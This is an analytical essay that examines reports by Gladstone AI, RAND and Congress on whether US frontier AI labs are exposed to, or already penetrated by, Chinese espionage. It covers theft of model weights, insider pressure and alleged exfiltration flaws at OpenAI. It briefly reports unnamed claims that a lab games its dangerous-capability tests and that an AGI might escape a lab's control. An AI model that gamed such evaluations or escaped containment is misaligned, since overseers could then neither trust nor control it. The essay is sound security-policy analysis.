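# Government-commissioned reports on whether US AI labs can resist state espionage

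## Who wrote the reports, for whom, and what needs protecting

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2024 a consultancy, a congressional commission and several House committees have argued that these companies protect their work too poorly to resist foreign intelligence services, especially China's. The consultancy, Gladstone AI, produced two of the main documents. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote *Defense in Depth* (the 2024 assessment), an action plan for the State Department. Harris and Harris (2025) wrote *America's Superintelligence Project* (the 2025 report), about what it would take to build and secure a national programme for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task.

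The usual scale for lab security comes instead from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the non-profit research organisation RAND. A second RAND team has since extended it. Both teams began by identifying what could be stolen.

### What a spy could take

A trained model's weights are a very large file of learned numbers. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without training it. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for one year) and a reported $78 million; Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. He also needs the architecture, the structure of the network before training, but he may be able to infer it from the file. The lab's monitoring and usage restrictions don't apply to the stolen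 copy.

The lab has two advantages as defender. The file can reach terabytes, so copying it takes time and leaves traces. Most staff who work with a model also never need to read the raw numbers, so the lab can give them access through an interface that resists copying.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the second RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain their value by comparing gains from better methods with growth in computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods meant that the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. The computing power that labs put into training grew about fivefold a year. Together, these raised effective computing power about fifteenfold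 a year. A rival who cannot buy enough chips can make up part of the gap by stealing these methods.

Stealing a training method also does longer-lasting damage than stealing a model's weights, because the weights become outdated while the method improves every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that makes language models far more usable by training them on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but would have gained an advantage in each later generation. A method is of little use without chips, data and engineers, which rules out most criminals and most countries, but not China. Harris and Harris single out China for its technical talent, its energy production and (for now) its access to chips.

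Secrets of this kind are also harder to guard than weights. Some of the most valuable can be stated in a few sentences, and experts at RAND's workshop said one could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Some stay valuable for years and others for weeks, until a competitor discovers the same trick independently.

A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of source code, too much to memorize, so a thief has to copy files and risk detection. The files give him a working version of the method, including the tedious engineering that a verbal description omits. If the stolen files include the software that guards the weights, he can also search it for flaws at leisure.

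A lab's plans cover what it will train next, how much computing power it has ordered, and how it lays out and guards its data centres. They give a thief no capability, but a rival government could use them to decide where to invest, and a saboteur could use them to choose a target.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It copies the original model's behaviour but not its weights, and it requires no break-in. RAND counts it among the 38 attack vectors in its 2024 study, but a customer with ordinary access can attempt it, so a proven case of distillation does not show that a spy got inside the lab.

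### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND team first sorted attackers' operations into five classes by staff, time and budget. They then asked more than thirty experts which attacks each class could carry out, and described the defences that would probably stop each class. Each level of defence includes the levels below it. The attackers and defences in the table come from RAND, and the size of each operation comes from definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

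| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Size of the operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
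| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
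| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | Weights on a fully isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

State intelligence services fall under two levels, SL4 and SL5. The top cyber powers can mount more than 100 operations a year at the SL4 level, but they reserve SL5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether a lab can resist state espionage therefore depends partly on how badly the state wants what the lab has. If frontier models matter as much as the Gladstone report says, SL5 is the relevant level.

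SL5 is the least certain of the five levels. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" the attackers each level is meant to stop, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024, RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5 because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and expected that a lab would need help from the national security community to reach it. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

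These levels measure protection against the theft of weights, not against sabotage. For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had to build a parallel scale, with 44 attack vectors and much more attention to people and conversation. A lab might reasonably sit at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods, so a claim that a company has "SL4 security" is incomplete unless it specifies the asset.

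### Exposed and penetrated

A security level describes what a system could withstand, not whether anyone has already got in. Much of the later dispute depends on this distinction. A lab is *exposed* if it has weaknesses that a capable attacker could use, even if no one has used them. It is *penetrated* if a hostile service already has agents or access inside.

Showing that a lab is exposed takes different evidence from showing that it has been penetrated. An outside team can establish exposure by finding an unpatched server or by walking into a building with a borrowed badge. To establish penetration, someone has to identify the agent, find the intruder's traces in the network, or learn of the operation from the attacker's side. Exposure makes penetration more likely, perhaps much more likely if the attacker is rich and determined. But inferring penetration from exposure requires an estimate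 of how often such attackers try and how often they succeed.

A lack of public evidence of state attacks does not show that none have occurred. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Penetrating a lab also doesn't guarantee the theft of its model weights. An agent on one research team may never come near them, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focus so heavily on dividing a lab's knowledge into compartments.

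The two Gladstone documents differ on this point, at least in their summaries. In 2024 Harris and colleagues warned that advanced systems "could be stolen". In 2025 Harris and Harris called frontier research "vulnerable to espionage and sabotage", then went further in the next sentence and called every US frontier lab "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party).

### Gladstone AI and the State Department

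The brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris founded Gladstone AI with Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Department of Defense. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with Jeremie Harris, describes the company as a four-person business that wrote reports and briefed officials on AI safety. Jeremie Harris also co-hosts a podcast on AI news. The authors know the field and have contacts in it, but they also make their living by advising on the danger they describe.

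In VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, Jeremie Harris said that the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation commissioned the 2024 assessment in October 2022; GZERO Media puts the date in November. The assessment cost $250,000. Harris said that the department wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis" and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding.

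The State Department paid for the assessment, and the title page is dated 26 February 2024 and marked "produced for review by the United States Department of State". According to a disclaimer on the same page, the contents are the authors' responsibility and do not reflect the views of the department or the US government.

Beall had left Gladstone by the time the report came out on 11 March. That day he launched a Super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, to campaign on AI safety. Harris told VentureBeat that the committee was entirely independent of Gladstone and that the firm had no say in the timing.

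### The congressional bodies

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) has more official standing than any consultancy. Congress created it in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China, and the party leaders in both chambers appoint its twelve members. Neither Congress nor the president has to act on its recommendations.

Two House committees matter most here. The Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which the House set up in January 2023, can investigate, hold hearings and publish reports, but it cannot send bills to the floor. The Committee on Homeland Security can send bills to the floor, and it oversees the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps private companies defend their networks. A committee report expresses the view of the members who approve it, which the executive branch may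 not share.

### The standing of the 2025 report

Nothing in the 2025 report supports the description of it in some press accounts as government-sponsored. Its front matter consists of a title, a month, two authors' names, Gladstone's email address and a note that the length of the redacted passages is random. The title page names no agency, unlike the 2024 title page, which names the State Department. The report also lacks the government disclaimer that a report written under a government contract would normally need.

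Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes Gladstone only as a firm that "consults for the U.S. government". The authors told Perrigo that the unredacted text had circulated inside the White House, which suggests interest at most. The White House did not answer his request for comment.

The USCC did not commission the work either. Harris and Harris cite its call for a "Manhattan Project" on AI as part of the background, but they were already more than halfway through their twelve months of research when the commission published that call in November 2024. The "government-sponsored" label most likely comes from the 2024 assessment, which the same firm produced for a government client.

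The available sources do not establish who paid for the 2025 report. Harris and Harris name no funder in the front matter, executive summary or introduction. Perrigo names none either, nor does the host of The Cognitive Revolution when introducing the brothers and their year of work in *Securing Superintelligence*. Jeremie Harris's statement about outside funding dates from March 2024 and concerns the earlier document. The redactions do not show that the government paid for the report, since private authors can also black out passages. On this evidence, the 2025 report is a private publication by a firm with government clients.

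| Document | Date | Who asked for it | Who paid | Redacted? | Agency endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 assessment, by Harris and colleagues | 26 February 2024; public on 11 March | State Department | State Department, $250,000 | No redactions in the executive summary | None; disclaimer on the title page |
| *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND | 2024 | No outside client named | Gifts from RAND's supporters | No | None |
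| USCC annual report | November 2024 | Congress, by statute | Congress | No | The commission's own view; binds no agency |
| The 2025 report, by Harris and Harris | 22 April 2025 | No client named | Not established | Yes | None known |
| *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 20 July 2026 | RAND itself | RAND's operating income, gifts and grants | No | None |

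## The State Department's 2024 assessment

Gladstone's founders helped create the demand for their own assessment. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris began briefing US officials on AI risk in 2021. At many of the early briefings, officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. Late that year the brothers found an office with the right mandate, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear technology. In October 2022, after briefings from Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, the bureau requested bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, and Gladstone won the contract.

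So the bureau had heard Gladstone's case before it paid for an assessment. It asked about much more than espionage, and Gladstone responded with a plan against two dangers, weaponization and loss of control (AI that its own makers can't contain). The plan covers lab security mainly because a stolen model could become a weapon.

### Two hundred conversations

TIME cites public records, rather than Gladstone, for the $250,000 price and for the commission's date of November 2022. VentureBeat says work started in October, but that is more likely the month when the bureau called for bids. In the plan's executive summary, Harris and colleagues say they developed it over thirteen months. The time from November 2022 to delivery on 26 February 2024 is closer to fifteen months, and they don't say when they started counting.

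The finished plan was 247 pages long. DailyAI noted that Gladstone made it available on request. People who didn't request it had only a thirteen-page executive summary and the passages journalists quoted.

The evidence came from conversations with "over two hundred stakeholders", including officials in the American, British and Canadian governments, the major cloud companies, AI safety organisations, and experts in security and computing. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* also lists top executives at AI companies and specialists in weapons of mass destruction. TIME names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among the companies whose workers took part.

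Harris and colleagues refer to "formal and informal contacts" at the labs. The phrase presumably covers people who spoke with or without their employer's permission. An employee talking privately has less reason to flatter the company, but he may know only his own part of it, and the company has no chance to correct him.

Two hundred conversations is a respectable number for a plan this broad, but we learn much less from them about lab security, because the same people also informed the proposals on chip exports, liability law, emergency planning and treaties. The summary doesn't give the number who worked at a lab, or how many of those knew how their lab guarded its weights. The evidence on security was testimony and the authors' interpretation of it. The summary mentions no tests, such as trying to get into a lab's network or offices.

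### The survey of November 2023

Before the plan, Gladstone gave the State Department a long background document, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023). It describes the leading models and companies, then identifies four sources of catastrophic risk: closed development inside the labs, open release of models, theft and piracy, and the sale of proprietary models.

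Two paragraphs of the 128-page assessment cover theft. One describes the leak of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released only to selected academic researchers. In March 2023 someone posted it for download on the message board 4chan. LLaMA is the only stolen model discussed in the two paragraphs, which don't mention any foreign intelligence service or break-in at a lab.

In the other paragraph, on the labs' defences, Harris and colleagues credit the labs with often making staff use models through a copy-resistant interface. But they "assess" that security at many frontier labs is inadequate against a sustained campaign of theft by a nation-state. In the survey's executive summary, they say more strongly that the labs "largely lack the security measures required" to stop states from copying their models. They cite no source for either claim. "Many" can't mean a large number here, since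 their table of key developers lists only three companies as US frontier labs: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Some of what a spy might want was already leaving the labs lawfully. Staff who change jobs take their expertise with them, and according to the assessment, leading Chinese labs had benefited from this and from researchers who had trained in top Western teams. Open models were also close behind proprietary ones. By the assessment's estimate, an open model with a similar training budget might arrive as little as nine months after a proprietary one. Its example is Falcon 180B, from a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, which came nine months after OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

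Based on those figures, a state that stole a model's weights in 2023 might have gained a year or less over one that waited. A government that thought a year would be decisive would still value that gain highly.

### From competition to theft

The argument that lab security is a national security problem starts with the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people in every economically and strategically relevant domain. The authors expect the first company to build it to take most of the profit. In passages of the plan that TIME quotes, they write that labs therefore have an immediate incentive to make their systems bigger as fast as they can, but no such incentive to pay for safety or security measures that bring no "direct economic benefits". They add that some labs pay for such measures anyway "out of genuine concern".

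The assessment's argument is less convincing for security than for safety, because a lab whose weights end up with a rival loses the lead it paid for. The lab therefore has a commercial motive to guard them, and keeping out criminal gangs protects its revenue. But keeping out a determined intelligence service costs far more, and much of the harm from failing would fall on people who own no shares in the lab. The argument is strongest where stopping a state would take more security than a lab can justify commercially.

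Poor security then makes theft possible. In the plan's executive summary, Harris and colleagues write that "the prospect of inadequate security" raises the risk that the most advanced systems "could be stolen from their U.S. developers". They don't claim there that anyone had stolen one. WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI*, which draws on the full plan, similarly reports that competition had led to disregard for security, which had exposed the country to the *risk* of theft by foreign actors.

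The sentence in the summary has little support. Harris and colleagues cite only their own survey, and the reference leads to the section on companies and their products instead of the two paragraphs on theft. That section does not assess anyone's security, and the paragraphs on theft offer only Harris and colleagues' own judgement.

In the last step, the thief turns the system against the United States. Training a frontier model is expensive, but the survey puts the cost of adapting a finished one for use as a weapon in the hundreds of dollars. It cites Alpaca, which researchers built on the leaked LLaMA with $600 of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). By some measures, Alpaca came close to an early version of ChatGPT on several tasks. Experiments on open models had also shown that anyone holding the weights can easily train the safety measures out. This can even happen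 by accident, with less than a dollar's worth of computing.

The harm from a theft would depend on what the stolen model can do, so this part of the argument is a forecast. In November 2023 the authors thought it plausible that AI would bring risks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction within four years. They expected this of the next generation of models, not of GPT-4, so their case for better security was mostly about protecting models the labs would soon have.

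### What lab staff said

The full plan goes further than the summary because it includes the views of people inside the labs. According to the plan, security at many frontier labs is inadequate, in "the private judgment of many of their own technical staff", to resist a sustained campaign of theft by a sophisticated attacker (quoted in Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*).

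The survey, which the same authors had submitted less than four months earlier, contains a nearly identical sentence. The survey's version uses "we assess" and refers to a "nation-state attacker", while the later version reports the private judgement of lab staff and refers to a "sophisticated attacker", which could also describe a well-run criminal group. The authors may have collected new opinions from staff over the winter, or their earlier assessment may already have rested on such opinions. The survey mentions conversations with researchers at large US technology companies, so these had begun before November. If the same conversations informed both sentences, the two should count as one piece of evidence.

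The assessment's own conclusion is that, without direct support from the US government, attempts to steal models would probably succeed, "if they have not already". The passage that Perrigo quotes includes no evidence that any had already succeeded.

Perrigo also describes some of the other complaints the authors heard, and in most cases he says how many people made them.

| Claim in the 2024 assessment | Whose judgement it is | Number of people |
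|---|---|---|
| Many labs could not resist a sustained campaign of theft by a sophisticated attacker | Technical staff at the labs, in private | "Many"; no figure |
| Attempts to steal models would probably succeed without government support, and may have done so already | The authors | Three |
| A lab takes a "lax approach to safety" to avoid slowing its work | Someone at an unnamed lab; the quoted words are the authors' | One |
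| A lab could not contain an AGI that tried to escape its control | Someone at an unnamed lab | One |
| A lab games the tests that check its models for dangerous abilities | An expert with "direct knowledge" of the lab's practices | One |

Three of the five concern how carefully a lab tests and controls its own systems, not how well it resists espionage. A lab could be careless about testing and control and still guard its model weights well, or the reverse.

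The claim about theft has the most sources, but "many" doesn't show what share of lab staff they were. Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that the project was a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their own labs were acting safely. People without such doubts had less reason to contact the authors. Harris also said that many of his sources had considered going public but expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. That is a believable reason for anonymity, but it meant withholding the names of the labs as well as the staff, so no company had a specific charge to answer.

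### The five lines of effort

The plan has five "lines of effort", only some of which concern lab security. In the first, the executive branch would set up an observatory to track the field, impose interim safeguards on developers, create a task force to oversee those safeguards, and control the supply chain for advanced AI, especially chips, all within one to three years. The second would prepare agencies for AI emergencies through training, warning indicators and contingency plans. The third would fund research into the safety and security of advanced AI and develop security standards for developers. In the fourth, Congress would make the safeguards permanent in law, with criminal and civil liability and a new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, that could write rules and issue licences. The fifth would extend the system internationally through international law, an international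 AI agency and a supply-chain agreement with allies.

Together, these measures would presumably mean that labs could no longer decide for themselves how much security they can afford. According to TIME, frontier companies would need the government's permission to train and deploy models above a certain amount of computing power, and a lab with poor security could be refused. This would address the incentive problem raised in the assessment, at least within the United States, because every American competitor would bear the same costs. Whether licensing is worth the expense is disputed separately.

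The plan also depends on lab security in a way that its summary doesn't make explicit. It measures the strength of its safeguards by the "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a system equal to the current best from scratch. In its worked example, a set of rules would keep this at 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, even on worst-case assumptions. But someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to train it, so a theft from one badly guarded server could eliminate the 18-month delay even if a government enforced every chip rule in the plan. The breakout time would then be however long the theft took, and chip controls could only limit how widely the thief ran the model.

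Stolen methods would shorten the timeline too. According to TIME, the full plan acknowledges the general problem that algorithmic progress could eventually make it impractical to contain AI by controlling computing power. It suggests that the new agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but acknowledges that this might harm the US industry and might be unworkable.

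The report also recommends that the authorities "urgently" consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for violations. Edouard Harris told TIME that this was "an extremely challenging recommendation to make" and that he and his co-authors had spent a long time looking for ways around it. But the recommendation follows from the report's reasoning, because protecting one company's weights from spies achieves little if another company gives away something nearly as good.

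### The June 2024 interview

Three months after the plan came out, the Harris brothers described what they had heard much more bluntly than the plan had. The Washington Times (2024) reported on 9 June that Gladstone had recently met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other leading AI companies for a security inquiry the brothers ran in coordination with the State Department. These meetings may have been among the two hundred conversations behind the plan, or they may have come later, since Gladstone had probably started on its 2025 report by then.

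To protect their sources, the brothers would not say which lab any story was about. They told the newspaper that some assessments of security issues they had come across were "totally untethered to reality" about national security. Jeremie Harris gave the example of staff taking their laptops "down the street to the nearest Starbucks" to work, a practice that would worry a professional.

He isn't quoted on what the laptops held or how many people did this, and both greatly affect how serious the risk was. A lab that let its staff carry model weights on a laptop would fail even RAND's SL2. A laptop that only connects to a well-guarded server poses a more ordinary risk, though a spy at the next table could still read research notes off the screen. Gladstone had also learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. The Washington Times presented this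 mainly as a risk of losing control of the AI rather than a risk of theft.

Edouard Harris said a security official at one lab had told an AI worker that the lab was not concerned about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's own work had appeared in China. As Jeremie Harris paraphrased the reasoning, China had no results of the lab's quality on the public leaderboards that rank AI models, "so therefore they must not have stolen".

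The inference is bad because it assumes that a thief would publish. An intelligence service could run a copied model in private. If it had copied training methods instead, the theft might have no visible effect until the next generation of Chinese models, when the improvement would look like ordinary progress. The absence of a look-alike is therefore some evidence against theft by a company that wants customers, but hardly any against theft by a spy agency.

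If the official really thought this way, the person responsible for noticing theft at that lab was looking in the wrong place. But an insider had described the conversation to Gladstone, and Edouard Harris then described it to the newspaper, so the account had been retold at least twice. It also concerns only one official at one lab, and is not evidence that anyone stole the lab's work. The State Department told the newspaper that Gladstone's work was one of many sources it might use, and Google DeepMind said that it took security seriously.

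Edouard Harris also said that security was "far lower" at smaller AI labs than at giants such as Google and Microsoft. He disputed the claim, made by people in the industry, that they can't slow down for safety and security because China would catch up. He argued that they have no lead to protect, because American work "is just being stolen on a routine basis".

That is a far stronger claim than the one in the February summary, where he and his co-authors wrote that systems "could be stolen". The Washington Times printed no case to support it, and the quotation doesn't specify who was stealing or what they took. "The stuff that we are developing here in the United States" could mean model weights, training methods, or the work of the small companies whose security he had just criticised. Start-ups could be suffering frequent thefts without any weights being taken from the largest labs. If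 he meant the frontier labs, his claim implies that a hostile intelligence service had already penetrated them.

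## The 2025 report's case that every frontier lab is penetrated

In June 2024, Edouard Harris complained that thieves were routinely taking American AI work, but he did not say who they were or what they took. Ten months later, in the introduction to the 2025 report, Harris and Harris wrote that, according to lab insiders, nation-states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They attribute this to their earlier investigation, which ran from 2022 to early 2024. But neither the summary of the 2024 assessment nor the passages that journalists quoted from it make a claim that strong.

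The 2025 report names no model, lab or country, and it doesn't explain how the insiders knew. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably seeing all of its work. The joke shows that staff had little faith in their lab's security, but the word "probably" suggests that they were guessing about the spying.

The executive summary's conclusion that China has almost certainly penetrated every US frontier lab draws on those older conversations and another year of research.

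### A year of interviews and a site visit

Harris and Harris say they worked for twelve months and interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, researchers and executives at the leading labs, and former hackers who had run campaigns for governments. They also interviewed constitutional lawyers, data centre builders and export control experts. Many of these people had no reason to know how a lab guards its weights, because the report covers power stations, chip factories, funding and the chain of command as well as spying. Harris and Harris mention "dozens" of AI researchers but don't say how many spoke about security or which labs they came from.

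Edouard Harris said on The Cognitive Revolution that the project began in the wake of *Situational Awareness*, an essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company's security in an internal memo. His essay predicted that the government would be drawn into superintelligence research before the end of the decade. The report came out ten months after the essay, so the twelve months may be a rounded figure or may include some earlier interviews.

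The authors wanted to know what a national superintelligence project would need to keep its work safe, so they didn't set out to determine whether a particular lab had a spy in it. They describe no examination of a lab's network, access logs or personnel files.

In November 2024, Harris and Harris joined a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals visiting a data centre. It housed AI computing clusters for a hyperscaler, one of the giant cloud companies. The operators came from "Tier 1" units, the most selective in the US military. They asked who had made the fire alarms, which company had built the data centre and where the minerals in the chips had been processed. Harris and Harris later spoke to people responsible for security at data centres that hyperscalers own and run themselves.

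The visit produced first-hand observations, which most of the report lacks. The team found uneven security. Taking photographs in the halls was hard, for example, but another action, redacted in the published text, would have been easy. The report attributes this unevenness to the lack of a common standard, since each operator protects whatever its customers' contracts require. However, the team visited a data centre, not the offices where researchers develop new methods, and most of what it found there concerned sabotage.

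Jeremie Harris defended the choice of experts on the podcast. He said that very few people know what a state can really do to a building or a computer, and that a technique known to them can invalidate an assumption on which a plan depends. That is a good reason to consult them, but the authors also give it as their reason for hiding many details, so an outside engineer can't tell whether the blacked-out passages would convince him. Jeremie Harris conceded that nobody has the full picture, and his brother said they published partly so that specialists could point out mistakes.

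### Where "almost certainly" comes from

The phrase in the executive summary closely follows one person's opinion. A former defence official with long counterintelligence experience told Harris and Harris that all the labs were almost certainly "severely penetrated" by the Chinese Communist Party. His background makes his view worth hearing, but Harris and Harris present it as an assessment, without a supporting case.

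He added that legislators would push for much tighter controls if they understood how far foreign nationals might have compromised the labs. Elsewhere, the report quotes a former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. He said that if legislators knew how compromised one lab "might be", they would want "to shut this all down". According to a footnote, he meant moving the most sensitive research elsewhere. The two remarks are so similar that they may come from the same man. Even if they don't, the executive spoke only of what might have happened at one lab.

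A third source, a former OpenAI researcher, raised the subject while disputing Harris and Harris's claim that most lab executives underestimate foreign spying. He thought OpenAI's leaders understood the threat but didn't care, because they expected only a light punishment for bad security and feared losing the race if they slowed down. He said they know that the Chinese have "probably penetrated them". He then called all this "just my guess" and said he had no direct knowledge of what the leaders were thinking. Harris and Harris print the caveat in full, along with a note that not everyone shares his view. But his guess about what executives believe is very weak evidence that Chinese intelligence has penetrated OpenAI.

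Much of the authors' case rests on inference. China wants the technology, has a large and skilled intelligence service, and faces weak defences, so they conclude that it must already have succeeded. On the podcast Jeremie Harris said there was "no way in hell" that it had not. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made a more cautious version of this argument to Perrigo. He pointed out that criminal gangs had already obtained Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that China's services are far more capable than those gangs. He called this a mismatch between attackers and defenders, but didn't claim that the Chinese had got in everywhere.

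Harris and Harris even recommend assuming that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret of every US lab and has passed them on to China's leading companies. They admit that they have no specific information about which companies these are, but list Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and perhaps smaller firms such as DeepSeek as likely recipients. A security planner could sensibly adopt that assumption without believing it, to prepare for the worst. In the executive summary, however, they present the penetration of the labs as nearly certain.

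The report gives less support for the claim that all frontier labs are penetrated than for the claim that some are. Where it identifies a company in its testimony about security, the company is almost always OpenAI, with one allegation about Google. On the podcast, Jeremie Harris said that OpenAI staff had begged him not to reveal that they had talked, while Anthropic staff seemed comfortable disagreeing with their leaders. He added that no lab was spending nearly enough on security. That may be right, but the published text contains no specific evidence of a spy or a break-in at Anthropic.

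### People under pressure

The report's case about staff begins with where they come from. A senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad, and that a "pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals. The first group includes people from every country outside the US. The report gives no number for the second, which the executive summary calls "a large fraction". The estimate may well be about right, since someone inside a lab can see who their colleagues are, but it is one person's impression.

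China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, could pressure such employees through relatives and property in China. Intelligence professionals who had worked against these operations said the pressure typically starts with small penalties for the family, such as poorer access to healthcare or a blocked career. It can then rise to confiscating property, imprisoning relatives or making them disappear, and threatening the target in the US. Several former officers said the ministry selects people by Chinese ethnicity, not only by citizenship, so some US citizens are targets too.

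This part of the report is more credible than the claims about what lab executives think, because the sources had direct experience of the subject. It explains how a loyal employee could become an unwilling spy, but none of the sources describes this happening to a frontier lab employee. Harris and Harris acknowledge how much Chinese researchers have contributed to American AI, and on the podcast Jeremie Harris cited the wartime internment of Japanese Americans as a warning of where such an argument can lead.

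A former senior national security executive gave the example of a power cut that spread from Oakland to Berkeley, where a dormitory lost electricity and most of the campus lost its internet connection. The dormitory's resident assistant told counterintelligence staff that the Chinese students were panicking because they had to check in at set times and now couldn't. If they missed a check-in, the executive said, "maybe" a mother's insulin would not arrive or a brother would not get permission to travel.

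The "maybe" suggests that the insulin and the travel permit were the executive's illustrations of what could happen, not punishments anyone had recorded. When Edouard Harris retold the story on The Cognitive Revolution, he dated the power cut to around 2019 and said the brother stood to lose a job opportunity rather than a trip. By then the story had passed from the students to the resident assistant, then to counterintelligence staff, the executive and the authors. If it is accurate, China was keeping close track of young people abroad who, as Harris said, had no particular connection with sensitive work. Some of them may later have joined AI companies, but the story doesn't establish that any did, or that anyone asked them to steal.

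The claim about Google comes much closer to the accusation. The report cites a former senior intelligence official who described non-public cases in which China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to students at Chinese universities. The official thus alleges actual losses from a company that owns a frontier lab. The report doesn't specify the year, the field of research or how it left the company. "Unpublished" could cover anything from a closely held training method to a paper that Google was about to release. The wide distribution suggests the research was less valuable, since an intelligence service would normally want to conceal the theft of a vital secret.

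Harris and Harris have better evidence for a simpler claim, that people at the labs talk about confidential work. They report that as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers with friends at OpenAI, they were receiving updates on confidential training runs. They still find Silicon Valley gossip a surprisingly reliable guide to what the labs will do next. This evidence comes from their own experience rather than an anonymous source, and it reflects badly on their friends' employers. If two outsiders could learn this much without trying to spy, a trained intelligence officer could probably learn more, without threatening anyone's family.

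The authors argue that hiring makes the problem worse because researchers recommend people they know from social networks, many of which an outsider can map from public information. Some labs also watch for staff who talk to the wrong people, but those people may be American officials. One former researcher said that labs were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of speaking to the government. The authors conclude that China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington does, because US agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies, while China is willing to.

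### Two flaws at OpenAI

A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris their most specific account of weak security at a lab. He claimed to know of several critical flaws in the company's systems, and the report describes two.

One problem allowed users to do something that is redacted in the published text, which could include accessing the weights of OpenAI's most valuable model. The other, in the researcher's judgement, would have let any employee copy weights off the servers without detection. Red teamers, the people a company asks to attack its own systems, had found this second problem and recorded it in internal documents and on the company's Slack.

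With only one of the flaws, a thief who reached the weights would still have had to get a huge file out of the building, or one who could move files unnoticed would still have needed the right file. With both, he would have needed only a job at OpenAI, not the hacking skills of a state. On RAND's scale, stopping a single employee with access is the task of SL3, so a lab with both flaws would have failed at a level below the two meant for states. The pressure on staff is also most dangerous in this case, because one frightened employee could have achieved what would otherwise take a large cyber operation.

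According to the researcher, staff had reported both problems to security teams and management, who left them unaddressed for months. He didn't know whether anyone had since fixed them. The report gives no dates, and accounts differ slightly. In the report, red teamers found the removal flaw, but on The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris described an insider who had discovered both flaws while "digging around". Perrigo mentions a Slack report and months of delay for only one of the two flaws. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims appeared outdated.

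The account comes from one person, but it is more testable than anything else the authors heard. If the internal documents and Slack messages exist, OpenAI can find them, and so could an investigator with the power to demand them. They would show that the lab was exposed, though the researcher doesn't claim that anyone used the flaws.

Harris and Harris try to close that gap in a footnote, reasoning that if they had heard about these flaws, adversaries such as China probably had too. But they heard because a former employee chose to tell people who investigate lab security. China would have needed its own source, and Harris and Harris can't assume it has one, because that is what they are trying to show.

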